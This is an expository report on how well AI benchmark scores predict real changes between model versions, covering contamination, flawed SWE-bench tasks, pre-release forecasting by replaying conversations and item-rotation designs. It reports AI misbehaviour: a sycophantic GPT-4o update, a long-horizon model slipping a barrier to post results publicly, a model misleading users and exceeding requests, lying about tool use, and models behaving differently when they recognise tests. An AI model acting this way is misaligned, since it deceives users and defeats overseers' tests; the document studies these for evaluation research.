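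Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *VeRA* that making test items harder can restore room for differences between models' scores. They gave 16 models 14 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Seven models scored at least 90 per cent, and the top four were within 1.4 points of one another. The researchers then had a language model make each problem harder. On the new problems, no model scored above 79 per cent, and the top four were spread over 11.5 points. The order of those four is still uncertain because there were only 14 problems.

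### Defective items and the SWE-bench audits

Some items are impossible to pass fairly because the question is unclear or the scoring rule rejects right answers. Other items accept wrong answers. As long as every version fails an impossible item, the bias is constant and cancels out when versions are compared. Impossible items matter more as scores approach the ceiling, because they make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

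The best-documented case is SWE-bench, which uses real bugs from open-source software. A model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a fix that passes the project's own tests, which it can't see. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks kept after software engineers reviewed 1,699.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 were flawed. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the full set. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly reported that 59.4 per cent of all the benchmark's tasks were flawed. Epoch AI had earlier called the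 benchmark's error rate relatively low, which is more consistent with 16 per cent than with 59. The true share may be higher than 16 per cent, because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may have tests that accept incorrect fixes.

In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests passed only repairs written in one particular way. One task is to change how a program draws diagrams, and its tests load a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions. A correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

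As a model's score rises, flawed tasks can account for a larger share of its failures. A model that solves 40 per cent of the 500 tasks fails 300, and at most 82 of those failures, or 27 per cent, can be on tasks the audit found flawed. The best published score had reached 80.9 per cent, which leaves about 95 failures, and up to 86 per cent of those could be on flawed tasks.

Some models passed flawed tasks, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For comparison, the best score on the suite had risen by six points, or 30 tasks, in the preceding six months. In one of the 31, the tests require a parameter named edit_only, which the description doesn't ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 placed the parameter in about version 4.1 of the software. It had evidently learned what the real fix contained from public text. A flaw doesn't affect the comparison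 between versions while they all fail the task, but it becomes a growing bias once a newer version has seen the solution.

To find out how extensive such exposure was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of some tasks. OpenAI published examples but didn't report how often this happened, so the exercise proves that the models had seen some tasks but doesn't show how much this raised their scores. The Decoder also points out that OpenAI might benefit from retiring a suite on which its rivals score well.

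OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several programming languages. Some testers, including the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), were already switching as scores on Verified approached the maximum, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The new suite also lost value quickly, as the success rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

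OpenAI audited that suite in July 2026 and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Software agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the suite), and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

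These figures imply that some recent success was unearned. A score of 80.3 per cent is about 587 tasks. By the lower count only 531 tasks are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The agents classed only about 30 tasks as having tests so loose that an incomplete repair passes. To pass the other broken tasks, the model must have guessed, already known or looked up a requirement that the task didn't state. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the suite after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

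Tests that accept bad work can also exaggerate progress. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the research organisation METR had four maintainers of open-source projects judge 296 repairs written by AI models for Verified tasks. After an adjustment for how strictly the maintainers judged human repairs, their acceptance rate was on average about 24 points below the automatic score. That gap alone would not distort a comparison of versions, but the acceptance rate also rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, which suggests that b was growing. METR considers this second finding statistically weaker.

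### Why reuse can do less harm than theory suggests

In theory, repeated testing can wreck a suite even if the answers stay secret. Suppose a test has 500 true-or-false questions and entrants learn only their total score. A team that knows nothing about the subject submits k sheets of random answers. It reverses every answer on the sheets that score below half, so that each sheet now scores slightly above half, and then answers each question by a majority vote of the sheets. Its expected score on n questions is about

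Φ(0.8 × √(k/n))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. With 500 sheets for 500 questions the team scores 79 per cent, and on fresh questions it would score 50.

Image recognition researchers had reason to worry that their test sets had lost value, because they had compared programs on the same few sets of photographs for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set. But the programs ranked in almost the same order, and each point gained on an old set corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one.

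Overfitting should have produced the opposite pattern, with recent gains smaller on the new photographs, as in the twin example. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that reusing the old ones had done no visible damage. Measuring change with the old sets would have given the right direction but slightly underestimated the progress.

Two features of ordinary research help explain this. First, developers try changes they expect to work instead of submitting random answers, and a change that raises the score on several hundred items usually does so because it makes the program better. Second, successive programs make many of the same mistakes, so luck causes only small differences between their scores, and a developer who keeps the highest-scoring program gains little from luck.

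The finding should reassure people about reuse but not about contamination, because the image programs learned from a separate set of training photographs, while a language model may have been trained on the test itself. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that small models of the GPT-2 type, a design from 2019, reached strong scores on a public leaderboard after training on public test questions, yet had no meaningful ability on other material.

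### Fresh twins of language-model suites

The most careful recent comparison of old and fresh items is by Cheng and colleagues. For each original problem, a language model wrote a template, a program that picks new values, and a program that computes the answer. The researchers used the answer program only if it reproduced the known answer to the original problem. They then gave the originals and the variants to 16 models, five times each.

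| Suite | Original problems | Originals | Variants | Change | Models that scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1,319 | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, little known) | 100 | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 | 16 of 16 |

The best explanation for the drops is familiarity with particular problems. Rewriting doesn't seem to make problems harder in general, because scores on GSM8K and Beyond-AIME barely moved. Scores fell sharply only on problems that are both hard and widely known, and the drop was twice as large for the year whose problems had circulated longer. The ranking of the drops stayed the same when two other language models wrote the variants. Some wrong answers followed the old solution too closely, for example by treating a grid as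 square when the new one was not.

The size of the drop is less certain than the paper suggests. Its 95 per cent interval for AIME 2024, 11.4 to 17.0 points, accounts only for the choice of models. It treats the 30 problems as fixed, which is the mistake Clark described, and a few problems that became harder with new numbers could shift the average for all 16 models at once. The researchers also acknowledge that only the developers' training data could confirm contamination.

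Comparisons between versions depend on how much the drop varies between models. On AIME 2024, the models ranked similarly on old and new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points. Comparing either with a model that had an average drop would give a badly wrong difference. On GSM8K the correlation was lower, at 0.71, although familiarity had no visible effect there. Nearly all the models score close to 95 per cent on that suite, so a little noise can reorder them.

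Older twin studies are harder to interpret. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two small models did worse on reworded science questions than on the originals. The models had written the paraphrases themselves, and the study did not include a little-known suite for comparison, so either imperfect rewording or memorization of the originals could explain the drop.

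### What the remedies leave open

Keeping the items private prevents most contamination, and OpenAI says it is investing in privately written tasks for this reason. But outsiders can't look for defects in items they never see, and the SWE-bench audits suggest that even careful screening misses many. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, asks every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the hidden requirements its tests assume, its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. The owner of a private suite could publish the scores and the checks, but could hardly list the hidden requirements without giving items away. Testing a hosted model also sends the private items to its provider. The shop should check whether its contract lets the provider train on customers' requests before it relies on its 200 items for years.

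Limiting submissions works well against selection by score. If the team with the random answer sheets could submit only 10 instead of 500, its expected score would fall from 79 to about 54 per cent. The limit doesn't help with items that have already leaked, and a developer can still tune on its own lookalike suite. The limit also makes it harder to do the repeated runs that reduce prediction noise.

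Items published after a model's training data ends can't have been in that data. When comparing two versions, the tester needs items published after the newer version's cutoff. A problem published between the two cutoffs can't be in the old version's training data but may be in the new version's, which creates the growing bias the tester wants to avoid. If the provider has retired the old version, the tester also needs some way to link the old and new editions of the test.

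Programs can renew test items cheaply. Cheng and colleagues spent about $100 on templates for all 1,319 GSM8K problems and about $11 on each AIME problem, and expert auditors accepted all 220 of the competition-level items they checked. This works only where a program can compute the answer, which excludes most of what the shop's assistant does. Making items harder is less reliable than renewing them. Auditors initially accepted only 75 per cent of the hardened problems, and average accuracy rose from 31.8 to 44.6 per cent on the supposedly harder versions of one set of olympiad problems.

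Testers can also look for leaks and set the affected items aside. A positive result is usually, but not always, convincing evidence of a leak. All four base models that Qin and colleagues tested wrote out 12 to 15 per cent of the WinoGrande suite, probably because its sentences come in near-identical pairs and a model can compose one from the other. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) instead asks models to fill in a missing part of a multiple-choice question. Three leading models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on older public ones, but they still guessed some of the new ones, which they can't have memorised.

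A leak check that finds nothing proves little, because a model may have learned from an item without being able to recite it. Versions may also differ in how readily they recite. If a developer trains the new version not to reproduce text word for word, a leak check will find fewer items in it than in the old version, even if both learned from the same ones. A tester who discards items should therefore drop any that either version reproduces and compare both versions on the rest. This keeps the comparison paired, but some of the remaining items may have leaked without either version reproducing them.

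## Whether test results predict change in real use

A fresh twin of a fixed suite shows whether a gain on that suite carries over to new items of the same kind. But users may bring different kinds of tasks, or care about qualities that neither suite measures. Learning how well tests predict changes that users will notice requires comparing test results from before a release with what happened after it.

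### Two faults that passed the checks

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Three days later, OpenAI began to restore the old version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. Staff ran sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, and some felt its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of real users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. The users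 seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and it launched the update despite the testers' doubts.

The A/B test is the most instructive failure because its items were as fresh and realistic as possible, but its scoring was flawed. OpenAI judged the versions partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The update had also added those ratings to the reward signals used in training, so the test partly measured the same thing that training had increased. A few dozen old questions with a scoring rule for flattery might have revealed the problem, but new questions alone would not have.

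OpenAI then added tests for flattery and gave more weight to its testers' impressions. It also promised that problems with personality, reliability or honesty could block a release even when the metrics were good.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the Claude faults of August and September 2025 to three bugs in the serving systems, not to the model. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for very long texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes dropped the most probable next token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

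Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and a trial on a small group of users. These missed the damage, partly because Claude often reaches the right answer despite an isolated mistake. Users had been reporting problems since early August, but Anthropic at first couldn't tell these reports from the usual complaints. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations.

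A rough calculation shows how hard the routing bug was to detect at first. It began by affecting 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose it turned half of the affected answers from right to wrong. A suite's score would then fall by 0.4 points, and with the variance used earlier for shared items and one run, detecting that takes about

7.84 × 0.168 / 0.004² ≈ 82,000 items

At the peak of 16 per cent, on 31 August, the score would have fallen by 8 points, which a test of about 200 items could detect. The test would detect this drop only if its requests went through the same faulty router as customers' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, and it has developed tests that more reliably distinguish working set-ups from broken ones.

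### Similar cases in 2026

Anthropic had a comparable problem the following spring with Claude Code, its programming assistant. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in the product around the model. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Internal tests had shown a slight loss of quality, which Anthropic accepted in return for faster answers, but users disagreed with that choice. Another change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour's break, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn as well, so Claude seemed forgetful. Anthropic did not catch the bug through code review, automated tests or staff use. A test suite that gives a model one task after another would be unlikely to reveal it, because none of its sessions sits idle for an hour.

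The remaining change, an instruction to keep answers short, passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers deleted lines of the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop for two Claude versions. Fixed items could therefore detect the fault, but the earlier testing had not included the right ones. Anthropic now runs a broad suite for every change to these instructions.

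Tests miss some changes because nobody would think to look for them. OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a training reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. Users had complained of an overfamiliar tone, and a researcher who had noticed the mentions asked colleagues to count them. In real traffic, use of "goblin" had risen 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", so its answers used the word almost 80 times as often, on average, as other answers. Model diffing might find such a habit earlier if its prompts included that setting.

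Tests designed for short tasks can also miss behaviour that appears in longer ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving staff limited access to a model built to work alone for long periods. The model was told to post the results of one task only on the company's internal chat service. After about an hour, it found a weakness in the barrier around it and published them on a public website for code. Earlier models had given up at the barrier, so the existing tests had not revealed this persistence. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It reports that improving the model's results on those tests also made its behaviour in use safer. This is some evidence that tests built from real use can predict it, though OpenAI gives no figures.

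These accounts all describe faults the tests missed, which makes the tests look worse than they are. When a test catches a fault, the developer usually fixes it and publishes nothing. An exception came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) reports that internal tests had shown the model was more willing to mislead users about its actions and to go beyond what they had asked for. The comparison was with the previous version, GPT-6 Astra; Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) states this for the first fault. Nobody can check that result against real use, because the public never got the model.

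### Replaying real conversations

To find out how often tests are right, someone has to write down predictions before seeing the outcome and then check all of them, including the dull ones. OpenAI's researchers did this for a method they call Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe these steps:

1. Draw conversations at random from the old version's recent traffic, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
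2. Have the candidate version write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any to the list.
4. Have a language model judge every reply by fixed instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, judge the new version's real replies by the same instructions and compare the two rates.

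The shop could do the same with last month's chats. It would cut each one off right after the customer asks for a refund, let the new version answer, and count the refusals before releasing that version to customers.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. They left out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the others were kinds of deception, such as inventing facts or lying about tool use.

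The team made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome, and reconstructed those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards. For GPT-5.4, it registered a first set on 6 March 2026, which it says was before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the model had been in use for weeks but before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

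The main measure of error is the larger of two ratios:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies is off by a factor of 1.5 whether the true rate is 15 or 6.7. The researchers add half a case to every count to avoid dividing by zero.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across the three releases. The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

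Both figures are less impressive than they seem, because most rates change little between versions. Predicting, without any testing, that GPT-5.4 will have the same rates as GPT-5.2 also gives a median error of about 1.5, calculated from the 20 pairs of rates in the paper. The correlation between those predictions and the real rates is 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the simulation. The correlation is high mainly because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, which was already known.

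The simulation's usefulness depends on how well it predicts the behaviours that changed. These six examples, in cases per 100,000 replies, include its best and worst results.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
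| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The first row shows that lies about tools became three times as common, which the simulation predicted almost exactly. Emotional dependence, one of the listed behaviours closest to the GPT-4o fault, was forecast to fall slightly, but its real rate more than doubled.

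Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change, but the results do not support it. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no better on average (p = 0.66). It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be badly wrong wherever the change was large, and nobody knows before a release which behaviours those will be.

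In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had carried out a search. This behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their automatic search on a simulation of that release and found that it would have exposed the behaviour in advance. This is encouraging, but they already knew about the behaviour, which was also fairly common and is the only new kind of misbehaviour in the study. For GPT-5.4, the search of real conversations found nothing new. OpenAI's staff and users were noticing that this version mentioned goblins far more often, but the search was looking for misaligned behaviour, which doesn't include verbal tics.

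The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which ruled out a mismatch between the model and the users' messages. Most of the largest errors remained, so they must come from differences between the simulation and the real service, including how tools responded. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Errors in the harness can therefore distort these forecasts, as they can distort results from a fixed suite.

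Programming agents are harder to simulate, because one task may involve hundreds of actions on files and websites, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The team had another language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in only 11.6 per cent of pairs. This rose to 49.5 per cent after the simulating model was given the original conversation, a copy of the code, a file of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. That is close to the 50 per cent expected if the judge couldn't tell the two apart. A good forecast requires convincing responses, but the paper doesn't report how well forecasts for agents matched their behaviour after a release.

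### What lies behind 92 and 54 per cent

In the study's best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time, while the older tests did so 54 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats both figures and attributes the lower one to "standard tests", but does not give the number of comparisons.

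There were 13. The simulation got 12 right and the other suite 7.

The other suite, Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which earlier models gave bad answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that the suite is deliberately difficult and that its error rates don't represent ordinary use. It covers nine behaviours, all of them harmful content (harassment, hate, extremism, violence, self-harm, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, violent wrongdoing and non-violent wrongdoing), and none of the forms of deception. Nine behaviours over three updates make 27 comparisons, and the researchers kept those in which the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. On all 27, the simulation was right 20 times (74 per cent) and Challenging Prompts 16 times (59 per cent).

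The two methods disagreed on only five of the 13. The simulation did better on all five, but the coin-toss test needs at least six disagreements to give a significant result. On the full 27, the simulation did better on six and worse on two, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Three of the simulation's five wins were on extremism. No version had failed any extremism item in Challenging Prompts, so the suite could not predict a change, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. The simulation predicted a change each time, but on very little evidence. Its rates for the old and new versions were 0.7 and 1.3 per 100,000 conversations for the first update, 1.9 and 1.3 for the second, and 0.8 and 1.3 for the third. Each simulation had about 200,000 conversations, so each difference is about one case. Without extremism, the simulation scores nine out of ten and the suite seven out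 of ten.

The paper also compares the predicted rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than an estimate based on Challenging Prompts on six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047). The researchers had corrected a mistake in that estimate after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result should not count as confirmation.

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of changing the items. Challenging Prompts is older than the simulation, but it is also much harder, and its items were selected for past failures. An update could easily improve answers to the hardest requests while making answers to ordinary requests slightly worse. If the simulation better predicts change in real use, the most likely reason is that its items represent what users send. A fixed suite drawn at random from ordinary traffic would share that advantage until the traffic changed.

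### When a model recognises the test

Tests may also fail to predict real use if a model can recognise a test (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently when it does. A score can then change between versions because the new version is better at recognising tests.

Let m be the rate at which a version misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, k the rate when it does, and q the share of test items it recognises. The rate on the suite is

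(1 − q) × m + q × k

If the model never suspects a test in real use, the rate there is simply m. The following numbers are invented.

| | m (real use) | k | q | Rate on the suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 1% | 20% | 8.2% |
| New version, equally bad | 10% | 1% | 80% | 2.8% |
| New version, twice as bad | 20% | 1% | 62% | 8.2% |

In the second row, the suite shows a large improvement that customers will not see. In the third, the rate in real use doubles, but the suite doesn't detect it. Neither rerunning the items nor writing new ones in the same style will reveal these mistakes.

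Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. It can also leave testers unable to interpret a good result. In *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Ivanov quotes Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, a model that an outside firm, Apollo Research, had tested. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that the firm did not think its results were much evidence either way.

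Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They had another model look for written reasoning in which GPT-5.2 said it was being tested for good behaviour. They also counted "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone oversees or grades the model.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Says it is being tested | Metagaming |
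|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Replayed conversations therefore look about as natural to the model as real ones, while ordinary tests are recognizable as tests. Much of this difference is due to format. The copy of the model that sorted the transcripts often relied on clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, and it mistook some real conversations for tests because students had pasted in their homework.

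The first column is weaker evidence of behaviour than the other two. The AIME row suggests that a model that can identify a test when asked may never consider the question while working. The table also covers only one version, so it doesn't show how awareness of being tested biases a comparison of versions. A separate count in real traffic suggests that this awareness can change quickly. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being tested in 10.3 of every 100,000 replies, and GPT-5.4 did so in 2.2. A similar change on a test suite could move the score without any change in what customers get.

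### Limits of the forecasts

OpenAI invented the method, ran it on its own models and judged the replies with its own graders. Only OpenAI can see the data, so nobody outside the company can repeat the study. The researchers did disclose their mistakes, including that they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, which had made the simple forecast look worse.

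Using the same grader before and after a release can also hide the grader's errors. If it misses half of all lies in both counts, the forecast will look accurate although both rates are too low. Some categories also depend on the model's written reasoning, such as presenting a claim as true after identifying it as false in the reasoning. A later version that reveals less of its reasoning would therefore appear more honest.

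Rare harms need enormous samples. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, a tester needs about 3/r replies, where r is its rate. For a failure that occurs once in ten million replies, that is 30 million. OpenAI puts the practical floor of its experiments at about one in 200,000. Measuring a change takes more still. If a behaviour doubles from 2 to 4 cases per 100,000 and the two versions fail on unrelated conversations, detecting this with 80 per cent power takes about

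7.84 × (0.00002 + 0.00004) / 0.00002² ≈ 1.2 million replies

from each version. Developers still need hostile, hand-written tests for dangers of this kind, as the researchers themselves say.

The users in the replayed conversations were also responding to the old model. If the shop's old assistant always asked for a receipt before deciding, the customers in those chats have already supplied one, so the shop will not find out what the new version does if it doesn't ask. Customers who discover that the new assistant can change a delivery address will start asking for that, but last month's chats contain no such requests. In the GPT-5 series this problem mattered less than the mismatch with the real service, though no release in the study greatly changed what users could do with the model. The replay also covers only a single reply, so it may miss a fault that builds up over a long conversation.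 The researchers found no clear benefit from simulating several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

Rates in real use are also unsteady. For the median behaviour, the rate varied more while a single version was in service than it did between successive versions. Changes to the system prompt and changes in what people asked probably each caused some of this variation. A forecast can therefore miss the real rate simply because the traffic changed.

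### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers can't replay ChatGPT's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to publication. The researchers had three GPT-5-series versions write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The average error against real rates was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat results correctly identified the better of two versions 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

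This comparison comes closer to testing old items against recent ones than the one with Challenging Prompts does, because neither set was selected for difficulty. Recent conversations were clearly better, but conversations two or three years old were still somewhat useful. But the sets differ in more than age. WildChat's volunteers may never have resembled ChatGPT's ordinary users, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages.

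*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. When GPT-5.1 answered the old conversations, it showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although the models that originally answered them did not show this behaviour. A fixed set of ordinary conversations can therefore reveal a new fault, if someone reads or grades the answers for it. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to tools and long tasks as for the rest.

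Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because developers seldom show them a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for answers that conceal uncertainty roughly tripled.

The researchers also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. The researchers warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 hardly changed the order, but this cannot rule out the bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model. The agreement is also only between two tests, and no other developer has published the rates from real use that would show whether either ranking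 matches what its users experience.

A public collection can also be contaminated, and developers can tune their models to it once they know that auditors use it. The shop has an advantage over most outsiders because it can replay its own customers' chats through any version it is considering. A month after switching, it can count the refusals again to learn how far to trust its next forecast.

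## Designs that keep some items and replace others

The shop can keep 100 of its 200 old refund requests for comparison with retired versions and draw 100 new ones for each update so the suite stays current. NAEP's analysts recommended a similar overlap after the 1986 reading anomaly.

### Rotating panels

Government statisticians have long surveyed households this way. The Current Population Survey, the source of the monthly US unemployment rate, includes each household for four months, drops it for eight and includes it again for four more, so about three quarters of the sample carries over from one month to the next. Statisticians call this design a rotating panel, and H. D. Patterson worked out much of the theory in *Sampling on Successive Occasions with Partial Replacement of Units* (1950).

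The theory carries over to model versions. Suppose a tester runs the old version once on n items before it retires. For the new version, the tester keeps a share λ of those items, replaces the rest with new draws from the same population, and again runs each item once. Let σ² be the variance of a single score and ρ the correlation between the two versions' scores on the same item. The difference between the two averages then has variance

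2σ² × (1 − λρ) / n

The tester can do better by treating the two groups of items separately. The retained items give one estimate of the change, with variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/(λn). The replaced items give another, with variance 2σ²/((1 − λ)n). Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance reduces the variance of the result to

2σ² × (1 − ρ) / (n × (1 − (1 − λ)ρ))

The table uses the values from the earlier worked example of pairing, where σ² was 0.21 and ρ was 0.6.

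| Items retained | Calculation | Standard error with 1,000 items | Items needed to detect a 2-point change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain averages | 2.0 points | 8,200 |
| Half | Plain averages | 1.7 points | 5,800 |
| Half | Weighted | 1.5 points | 4,700 |
| All | Plain averages | 1.3 points | 3,300 |

With the right weights, keeping half the items secures about 70 per cent of the saving from keeping all of them. A tester who cares only about change should still keep them all. Replacing some pays off when the tester also wants to know how well the current version does on the whole population. For that purpose the best share to keep is

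√(1 − ρ²) / (1 + √(1 − ρ²))

which is 44 per cent here. Retained items help because the old results show whether they were an easy or a hard batch, and the tester can adjust for that. The gain is modest, as the variance is only 10 per cent lower than with a wholly new or wholly unchanged set.

Rotation makes a leak less damaging but does not prevent it. Suppose the developer trained the new version on the retained items, which raised its score on them by 4 points. With half the items retained, plain averages overstate the improvement by 2 points. The weighted estimate overstates it by 2.9 points, because it puts five sevenths of the weight on the retained items.

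The fresh items can serve as a twin suite for the retained ones. But with 500 items in each half, the difference between a version's two scores has a standard error of 2.9 points, so a leak that raised its score on the retained items by 4 points would usually go unnoticed. Replacing half the items each time still lets the tester retire every item after two editions.

### Putting two editions on one scale

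A rotating panel works only if the fresh items are as hard, on average, as those they replace. Testers often want harder ones, because models have solved the old ones. They then have to measure difficulty, and for this many use item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a common form, in which a model with ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

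p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of getting it right. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. In the simplest form, the Rasch model, a is 1 for every item.

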